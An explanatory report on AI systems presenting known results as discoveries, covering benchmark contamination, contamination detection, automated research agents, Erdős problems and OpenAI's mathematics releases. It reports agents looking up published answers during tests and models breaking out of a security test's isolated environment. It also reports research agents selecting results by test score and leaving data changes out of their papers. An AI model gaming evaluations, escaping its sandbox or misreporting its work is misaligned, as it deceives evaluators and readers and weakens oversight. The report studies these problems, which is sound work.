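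Disorder makes matching even harder. In an ordered crystal of two metals, each position belongs to one metal. In a disordered crystal, the two metals are distributed randomly over the same positions, and only their proportions are fixed. The standard method for calculating a crystal's energy needs a definite atom at every position, so researchers replace the random arrangement with a larger unit cell in which they assign each metal its own places. Databases contain many of these artificial ordered versions. A model trained on them will propose ordered crystals, and some of these will be ordered versions of known disordered materials.

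Near-duplicates were a central issue in the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023, its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 new materials. Leeman and colleagues concluded in a 2024 critique that it had made no new materials. Some products were misidentified because the X-ray data did not support the claimed structures, which is a separate problem from novelty. But about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the developers had listed as new ordered ones. Nature later corrected the paper, as Chemical & Engineering News reported in January 2026.

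### MatterGen and the tantalum–chromium oxide

MatterGen is a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures and can target a requested property. Zeni and colleagues presented it in Nature in January 2025. The first version of their manuscript counted a structure as new if it was not in their reference data. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee cited Leeman and colleagues' critique and called this definition "certainly not enough".

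In response to the objection, the developers wrote a new matching program that checks whether a generated crystal could be an ordered version of a known disordered one, added 117,700 disordered structures to their reference data, and redid their analyses. The referee was satisfied and supported publication.

The same referee had also criticized the lack of any experiment. The developers asked MatterGen for materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They chose four of its proposals, and a partner laboratory managed to make one, TaCr₂O₆. In the product, tantalum and chromium atoms shared the same positions, whereas MatterGen had predicted separate positions for each metal. The developers reported this disorder but told the referees that the material was novel.

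Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that a crystal reported as new was a known material. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971, and others worked out its structure in 1972. The published descriptions of the old and new crystals look different because the oxygen atoms around each metal seem to point in different directions. Turning one crystal by 90 degrees makes the atoms line up within measurement error.

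Juelsholt also reanalyzed the developers' X-ray data. The developers had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Assuming realistic vibrations, Juelsholt estimated that 43% of the metal in the sample was tantalum. That is somewhat closer to the old compound (50%) than to the prediction (33%), but the comparison is not very secure. Fixing the vibrations at a much lower value gave 41%, which is slightly closer to the prediction, although the fit was much worse. Juelsholt also cautions that the 43% could be wrong because the developers did not describe their instrument.

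MatterGen's training data contained at least three artificial ordered versions of the old compound, all with equal amounts of the two metals. The disordered compound itself was in the reference data that the developers used to check novelty, although the abstract says it was in the training data. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so the proposed material is a near-duplicate of training structures rather than a copy of one.

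It is not fully clear why a check designed for disorder missed a disordered compound in its own reference data. Juelsholt blames the difficulty of modeling disorder and the arbitrary choice of unit cell, which can make the same structure look like two. This explanation is inferred from the outcome, since the paper does not report running the developers' program on the two structures. The difference in composition may also have contributed, because tantalum makes up a third of the metal atoms in one crystal and half in the other, which could lead a program to classify them as different.

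Chemists dispute whether that difference makes a material new. Tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this type of crystal, so the number of "new" compositions is unlimited. Juelsholt would accept one as a discovery if nobody had explored that part of the range, or if the exact proportions gave the material a valuable property. Neither condition is met here, because chemists already knew this range and the new material's measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the old one. MatterGen's task was to generate a stiff material, and it generated a less stiff relative of a compound in its training data, though that data did not include the compound's stiffness.

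Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, and the *Peer Review File*, which contains their case for novelty, predates the criticism. Judging by the evidence in both documents, the material they claimed as new is new only under the weakest of the usual definitions, which is that nobody had listed its composition before.

The case doesn't show that MatterGen mostly reproduces known materials. Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among its published predictions and found only some iron-based oxides, which the developers had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. The developers also tested whether MatterGen could rediscover known materials that were absent from its training data, and found up to 2,500 ordered and 8,250 disordered matches among the structures it generated unprompted. Because nobody presented these matches as new materials,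 they are good evidence that some of MatterGen's proposals can exist.

Cr₂MoO₆, one of the three proposed compounds that the laboratory failed to make, had a different problem. Before publication, a referee pointed out that chemists had already made it at high pressure and temperature and reported it in 1978. The developers replied that their program had classified it as novel because the database they relied on did not list it. Better matching cannot catch an omission like this. Similar omissions can also lead to known mathematical results being reported as new.

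## What a language model has already read

Researchers could check PDBbind for near-duplicates between its training and test sets because both were public. This comparison is usually impossible with a large language model, because there is no split to inspect and developers rarely publish all the text they use. Even with access to the training data, searching for the exact test questions would not be enough, since the model may have learned the answers from a paraphrase, a translation or an online discussion.

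*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can get the answers to a test. Keeping the test private blocks only one of them, the presence of the questions in the training data. If researchers write secret questions about genetic diseases from published case reports, the model may have learned from the same reports. If the task is to predict which gene causes a disease, and geneticists identified that gene before the training data ends, the model can recall it. A new question can also follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model gets it right without the intended reasoning. Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test.

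Angulo and colleagues call all of these contamination, though the term usually means only that test material was in the training data. As with leakage, whether earlier access is a problem depends on the claim. A model that answers doctors' questions, for example, can legitimately have learned from case reports. Two outside coders checked 41 documents for the study, 21 from seven organizations and 20 evaluation papers. None addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed, so the study's more detailed counts are less reliable.

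### Rewritten exam questions in an open model

GPQA Diamond is a widely used science test with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Liquid AI, *GPQA Diamond*). The best models now get about 95% of them right, and Vals AI no longer adds new models to its leaderboard for the test (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, a much smaller German and English model, disclosed that they had trained it on rewritten versions of these questions.

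Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain how test questions got into their training data. One of their datasets was meant to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard tests. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels them "train" by default. The developers' program selected questions by that label, so it added paraphrases of the test questions, both in English and in machine-translated German. The developers had published the dataset, so outsiders were able to find the paraphrases soon after release.

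The scores had shown no sign of the contamination. During the stage of training that included the rewritten questions, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Scores on other tests rose by similar amounts, including 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions and 18.3 points on a programming test. Some of the 11.1-point rise on GPQA Diamond (22 questions) may therefore be real improvement. Droste and colleagues did not train a second model without the rewritten questions, so the size of the inflation is unknown. They withdrew the scores and found that the same mistake had added questions from three other tests to the training data, though they had not used any of those tests to evaluate the model.

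They have since replaced selection by label with a list based on each test's original publication, which fixes the cause. They also now search the final training data for word sequences from their tests, though this would probably have missed many of the paraphrases and would certainly have had trouble with the German translations.

### How much rewritten questions help

Olmo 3 is another model with public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of its main training data and all the data from its fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, selected datasets. They used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they found the training texts with the closest lists and had a language model judge whether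 any posed an equivalent problem.

Researchers found equivalents in Olmo 3's training data for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for all the problems in MBPP, a set of easy ones. Many of these matches are probably not leaks in the ordinary sense, since different people often write the same simple exercise independently. The training data also contained exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, one of the tests its developers used to evaluate the model. They were in the data for the last stage of fine-tuning, during which the ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%.

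To measure the effect of such material, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a test and then tested it on both halves. The training data contained either exact copies of the questions or rewritten versions, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of rewriting.

| Test | Before | Exact copies, trained half | Exact copies, other half | Rewritten, trained half | Rewritten, other half |
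|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 |
| MBPP (easy programming) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training on rewritten murder mysteries helped as much as training on exact copies, and the gain was just as large on mysteries the model had not trained on. Accuracy on a different set of detective stories hardly changed. The model had become better at this type of puzzle, so a higher MuSR score was not evidence of better reasoning about crimes in general. Training on rewritten logic puzzles, by contrast, helped little or lowered the score.

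These experiments used far more test material than a model would normally encounter. In a more realistic experiment, only 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples were rewritten mysteries. Olmo 3 got 66.4% of the corresponding mysteries right, compared with 50.0% on the whole test after fine-tuning on clean data. Another model, Qwen3, scored 65.6% and 53.6%. On mysteries without a rewritten version in the data, Olmo 3 gained 4.4 points and Qwen3 lost 1.6. But Spiesberger and colleagues based the share of rewritten examples on how often equivalents of MBPP's easy exercises occur in real training data. They had found no equivalents of the MuSR mysteries there, so the experiment represents a heavily contaminated test rather than a typical one.

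### Looking up the answers during the test

A model can also get the answers after training. Deep research agents are language models that search the web, open pages and write an answer from what they find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several on medical questions, many of which are available on exam-preparation sites and forums. They distinguished between search results that only point to such sites or to the test's own files, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

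Only pages that contained the answer consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch opened such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 95% of those questions correctly, compared with 85% of the rest. Excluding the questions for which it opened such a page would lower its overall accuracy of 87% by less than three points, and part of that difference may arise because questions with answers online are easier.

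Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields. This figure appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions with its score on the 77 for which the search results contained no suspicious addresses, and those 77 may simply have been harder. The agent's searches found the actual answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points to its score.

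Frequent leaks do not necessarily cause much inflation. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could hardly have raised its score. Restricting the search to reputable sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but had leaks on 78% of the questions in a test based on PubMed articles.

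In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found similar behavior in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some agents found published solutions to security exercises, and others looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. These lookups led to successful solutions in at least 0.3% of records from the security test and 0.1% from the coding test. Cutting off web access is the main defense, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a security test's isolated environment.

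Text that users type into a model is another possible source of answers, and it has led to disputes over unpublished work.

### Detecting contamination

The simplest method is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. The sentence "A ball falls from a height of 20 meters onto soft sand" has 12 words and therefore five overlapping sequences of eight words. If all five appear in a training document, the document almost certainly contains the sentence. But all five sequences include "height", so replacing that word with "distance" removes every match. The method requires access to the training data and misses even light paraphrases. Comparing meanings, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, catches many of these paraphrases but requires much more computing.

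Some researchers who lack access to a model's training data search the web for test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It flagged 13.8% of them because more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences appeared in search results along with the correct answer. This shows that a developer could have collected those questions, but not that any particular model learned from them.

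Membership inference uses a model's word probabilities to look for signs that it was trained on a text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, and if it has learned from the text, few of these probabilities should be low. One common version, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely words and treats a high average as a sign of training. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, this works well for exact copies but less well for paraphrases. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of language-model theory, adds that later training based on human preferences can erase such signals.

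A single text is also weak evidence, because a plain sentence can be predictable even if the model was never trained on it. Some methods therefore combine evidence from a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 (60%) of the 335 trials where the researchers knew the correct answer.

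LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model definitely did not train on. It was right in 28 of 32 trials on simple models with well-documented data. On OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, it falsely indicated that the model had trained on questions from two tests. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the comparison questions differed in style or difficulty, and that this difference caused the false results.

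Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial questions, so it doesn't need unseen ones. With only 2,000 texts per dataset, the artificial texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the method was right in 12 of 32 trials. It was right in 23 when given nearly all the data, but most tests are too small to provide that much text.

The third method is CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It shows the model another question from the same test before the one being checked. An example usually makes an unfamiliar question easier to predict, but it may help less, or even interfere, if the model has already learned from the dataset. In the 32 trials on well-documented models, CoDeC's result indicated training every time, although the models had not trained on half of the texts. CoDeC can roughly indicate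 that a model has learned from a dataset or something similar, but it cannot distinguish a test's training questions, which developers may legitimately use, from its test questions.

The order of the questions can also reveal contamination. The test requires access to the model's probabilities and a published file whose questions are in an arbitrary order. A researcher shuffles the questions 99 times and computes the probability the model assigns to each shuffled version and to the original. If the model never learned from the file, the original has only a 1% chance of receiving the highest probability of the 100, so that result suggests contamination. The test misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model learned from them one at a time on different websites.

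Another approach is to write new questions that require the same skill, for instance by changing the names and numbers, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This requires no access to the model's probabilities or training data. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding on the changes before testing and reporting both scores with their uncertainty. But the new questions may be accidentally harder, and a small gap doesn't prove that the original score is free of contamination. In Spiesberger and colleagues' main MuSR experiment, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of the test, so the difference between familiar and new mysteries was less than one point. Tests built on unpublished problems avoid direct copies, but they can have the same weakness if the problems follow a familiar pattern.

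Some test authors put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly learned from a document that included it, though that document might only have discussed the marker. A model may have learned the questions even if it can't complete the string, because people who copy or paraphrase individual questions usually leave the marker out.

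Finally, researchers can compare scores on questions published before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the earlier score depended on recall. The comparison needs reliable dates and questions of equal difficulty. It can miss contamination if the later questions closely resemble older ones, as happened with the protein structures in Runs N' Poses.

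A related check uses a model trained before the test was published, but developers retire older models. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used this check in an audit of CLEVER, which tests whether models can write computer code and prove it correct. No Claude model still available was old enough, so the audit used GPT-5.1, whose developer gives a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024. The older model must also be capable enough for the task, since a low score could otherwise reflect limited ability rather than the absence of contamination.

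None of these methods can prove that a model is free of contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can supplement a public record of the training data but cannot replace it.

### AI systems that run whole studies

Some AI systems carry out an entire machine-learning study, from idea to finished paper. They handle the data themselves, so they could make the same mistakes as human researchers. On a public dataset, such a mistake would be hard to tell from contamination, because the underlying language model may already have learned from the data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided this problem by inventing a task. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

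Luo and colleagues gave this task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using language models available in 2025. To find out whether the systems would use the test labels during training, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of them at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then agree with only 80% or 70% of the labels, respectively, so a score clearly above that ceiling would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

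Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71.0% where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, including three scores of 100%. The code and records showed that the systems had exceeded the ceiling by testing their models on only part of the provided data, or on new data they had generated themselves, rather than by peeking. The generated data presumably had no flipped labels. Agent Laboratory also generated its own data in a run that stayed below the ceiling. Its papers disclosed neither change, and those by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes too.

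Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data. A score below the ceiling is weak evidence of this by itself, because a poor model could use some test labels and still score below it. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored under 60%.

Both systems used test results to decide which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five completed experiments and ranked them by their results on the training data and on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between models. In the original sets, better-ranked experiments also had better test scores. In altered sets, they reversed the test scores, so the best-ranked experiment had the worst one. The systems should have made the same choices both times, because only the test scores had changed.

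In 200 trials with the original sets, Agent Laboratory chose the best-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time. With the reversed scores, this fell to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the system chose the worst-ranked experiment 49.0% of the time, up from 0%. Both systems make the error of picking the best of several models on test data, which had one of the largest effects in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. The error comes from their design, which gives the part that selects experiments access to the test scores.

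The choice of datasets and measures showed less evidence of selective reporting. When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of their difficulty, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets only when it was given the best previous scores. Easy datasets made up 47.1% of its choices with those scores and 18.0% without them.

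Luo and colleagues also gave each system two equally suitable measures of accuracy and flipped labels so that results would look worse on one. Neither system consistently reported the measure that gave the better result. The order of the measures in the instructions largely determined Agent Laboratory's choice, while The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setup.

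To see whether a reviewer could detect these faults, Luo and colleagues gave another language model 200 projects for each type of fault, half of which had it. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the system's logs and code as well. It judged this share of projects correctly:

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
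| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for papers by such systems. Real faults may be harder to find than these, however. The systems rarely or never produced some of the faults, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

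Even with logs and code, the model found 78% of the real faults and wrongly reported a fault in 30% of the projects without one. If 10 of 100 papers had a given fault, it would flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. A journal would therefore need someone to check each reported fault before rejecting a paper.

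## Known results reported as discoveries

Logs and code can help a reviewer find a leak, but showing that a correct result was already known requires an earlier publication. Since October 2025, people have announced several AI discoveries that others quickly traced to work that was already published.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

The best-known case involves the thousands of questions that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed before his death in 1996. They were scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones had answers, so he started an online list in early 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes his hope that modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

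On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that the company's GPT-5 Pro language model had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks himself and was praising the model's ability to search the literature. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, then claimed that it had found "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades.

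Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. It attributes part of the confusion to the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out a proof or finding a paper that contains one.

The word "open" caused the rest of the confusion. On Bloom's site, it means that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a slightly stricter description from earlier work, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. For many of the problems on the list, there is no sign that anyone had tried very hard to find a solution, but most people would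 take "open for decades" to mean that experts had tried and failed.

Two months later, regular users of the site made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that they believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself before any human had. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

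### Google DeepMind's test of 700 problems

Barreto also co-wrote the 24-author study by Feng and colleagues, led by a team at Google DeepMind. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, the team gave all 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, a mathematics agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia's built-in checker for proofs written in ordinary language marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 for specialists to examine.

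The graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. They judged 137 (68.5%) fundamentally wrong and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some terms in the problems have more than one valid meaning, and the team had not given Aletheia the conventions used on Bloom's site. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75, which was not trivial, but outside experts then noticed that Erdős's own wording was flawed, so the solution did not settle the question he had intended.

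That left 13 answers to the intended question, or 6.5% of those graded and 1.9% of the problems attempted. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known answer to one part of a problem with several parts | 654, 1040 |
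| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

In the last category, Aletheia correctly identified the problems as already solved, so it made no false claim to novelty. It fully or partly solved the other eight problems itself, but four of those solutions were already known.

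The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as checking went on, and the team also had to revise its results after showing them to outside experts and again after publishing them. All of these reductions came from reviewing the literature, not from errors in the mathematics. Searching for earlier solutions and confirming that each answer addressed the intended question took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

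Feng and colleagues consider even the four an upper limit, because they think it plausible that people found these solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. None would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of a student exercise for anyone who knows the existing results. The best is the solution to problem 1051, which human mathematicians and Google's AI systems later generalized in a separate paper.

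The old solutions were hard to find for a similar reason. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have realized they had solved an Erdős problem. The answer to problem 707, which people resolved without AI, was in an example Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question. A search for papers that mention the problem would not have found Hall's. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved were still listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

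### "Subconscious plagiarism"

For the four rediscoveries, the team read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied the solution directly from the earlier publication. But the logs don't record what the underlying model learned in training. Feng and colleagues therefore warn of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing knowledge from its training data without attribution. A rediscovery made this way would be a result of contamination.

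They present it as a risk and do not claim to have shown that it happened. Problem 397 is perhaps the most suspicious of the four. Aletheia disproved it with a simple counterexample, and someone later noticed that the problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems circulate widely online with their solutions, so a model could easily have learned this one. GPT-5.2 Pro, used with Harmonic's tool Aristotle, later produced the same counterexample. Both systems may have learned it from the same source, but two systems could also easily find a simple counterexample independently.

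A model can also apply a borrowed argument to an unanswered question. In early January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto stresses that this solution and those to three other problems closely follow human arguments. The one for 728 appears to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

The literature already contained a solution to problem 281, but the AI's proof is different. Feng and colleagues still include the problem in their table of new results by AI systems, which is reasonable if the table counts new proofs but not if it counts questions answered for the first time.

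### Why old answers dominate the successes

A high proportion of a model's solutions can be rediscoveries even when most of the listed problems are still open. Suppose a website lists 1,000 problems as open, but 300 of them have an obscure published solution. A model solves half of those 300, either because it learned from the solutions or because problems that someone solved in passing tend to be easy, and only 2% of the 700 that are truly open. Then 150 of its 164 solutions, or about 91%, are rediscoveries.

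The model then has 150 old answers and 14 new ones, so about 91% of its successes were already known, even though 70% of the problems were truly open. If a stronger model answers 30% of the truly open problems and still half of the others, it has 210 new answers, and the share already known falls to 150 out of 360, or about 42%.

Now suppose the researchers search the literature before announcing anything, and find 80% of the earlier solutions. They remove 120 of the 150 old answers and are left with 30 that look new:

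| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 150 | 150 |
| New answers | 14 | 210 |
| Share of old answers before the search | 91% | 42% |
| Share of old answers after the search | 68% | 12.5% |

With the weaker model, a careful team would still announce 44 discoveries, 30 of which were already known. This may partly explain why the number of new solutions in Google DeepMind's study kept falling. The same search is much more reassuring when the model can solve many truly open problems, so readers can't judge how far to trust the result from the quality of the search alone.

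The known share also depends on how many of the listed problems have overlooked solutions. If volunteers find most of these solutions and update the website, so that only 5% of the 1,000 listed problems still have one, the weaker model will produce 25 old answers and 19 new ones. The known share drops from 91% to 57% without any improvement in the model. A falling rate of rediscovery therefore doesn't prove that AI systems have become better mathematicians. The share of attempted problems that get new answers is a better measure.

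These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to work out. In the DeepMind study, nine of the 13 meaningful answers (69%) were already known, but many combinations of a model's ability and a list's quality would give that figure. Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems have an existing solution that Aletheia also missed.

### From forgotten problems to famous ones

An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem, since specialists would probably have heard of it. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. Nine prominent mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it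 to a leading journal without hesitation. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model could not plausibly have recalled a published answer, though it did use existing tools from a distant branch of mathematics.

A proof can contain old steps even if its theorem is new, and a dispute about such steps arose in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Astra also formalized each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI at first wrote that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least ten years. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the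 recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI later changed its wording about the lack of progress.

*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a mathematician's account of reading the work, describes a known technique presented as new. The manuscript's first claimed innovation was applying the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions, which researchers use to prove limits on how densely spheres can be packed. A paper posted in 2016 had already used this technique prominently, and OpenAI had not cited it. The mathematician argues that the model must have learned the step in training, because the relevant literature is small and the two passages are so similar. The suspicion is reasonable, but without the training data or a record of how the model arrived at the step, it is hard to rule out that the model derived it independently, though the missing citation is an error either way.

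### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000. The number attempted matters because 372 successes out of 400 attempts would imply a very different ability. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems attempted.

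At least some of these results are clearly new. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver near the edge of the region where the zeros lie. A computer has checked the proof. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier proof of such a sought-after result is unlikely to have been forgotten. The method is less novel than the theorem, since the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

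OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives errors as the reason, so the withdrawals are not evidence of rediscovery. By October 10, Leech and colleagues also counted 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

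No results were withdrawn for being old in the first days, but this is only weak evidence that everything else was new. A reader can find an error in the manuscript itself, but an earlier solution may be a remark in a paper on another subject. Google DeepMind's team found searching for earlier work harder than checking the proofs, even with only 13 meaningful answers. OpenAI's model used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result, so it can produce candidate discoveries much faster than people can check whether they are new.

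A computer-checked proof establishes that a statement is true, but not that it is new, or even that it is the statement the mathematicians who posed the problem had in mind. Leech and colleagues found complete proofs of this kind, written in Lean, for 42% of the results. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so it is hard to tell what the model had received before producing the others.

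OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for revising the papers and their citations and promises better citations in future releases. It does not give a count of rediscoveries or describe a search for earlier solutions. Specialists' reactions largely make up for this when the problem is famous, but readers have less reason to be confident that a solution to a minor problem is new.

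### The Maya site

A missing entry in a register caused the same confusion in archaeology. On October 18, 2026, Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google who notes that he is not an archaeologist, set AI agents to work on public lidar data from NASA. Lidar fires laser pulses from an aircraft through gaps in the trees and maps the ground beneath. He writes in *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours* that 48 agents searched images of about 1,200 square kilometers of jungle and flagged many possible Maya settlements.

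Miotti then asked the agents to search the literature and archives for undiscovered settlements. They replied that one major village did not seem to be registered. He sent a report to Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History, which answered on October 21 that it had no registered site at that location.

*AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the original version of Miotti's post, in which he wrote that "as far as anyone can tell, no one had reported" the site before. Several news outlets picked up the story before the archaeologist Sarah Parcak pointed out that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site. He and his colleagues had mapped it in a 2025 paper that also used NASA lidar data. On November 11, Miotti corrected the post and changed "discovered" to "(re)discovered" in the title.

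The institute's answer was accurate, but "not registered", like "open" on Bloom's website, only describes what is on one list. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Investigador de Google dijo que 48 agentes de IA descubrieron un sitio* that archaeologists made this point and fear that amateurs with automated tools will produce a wave of supposed discoveries.

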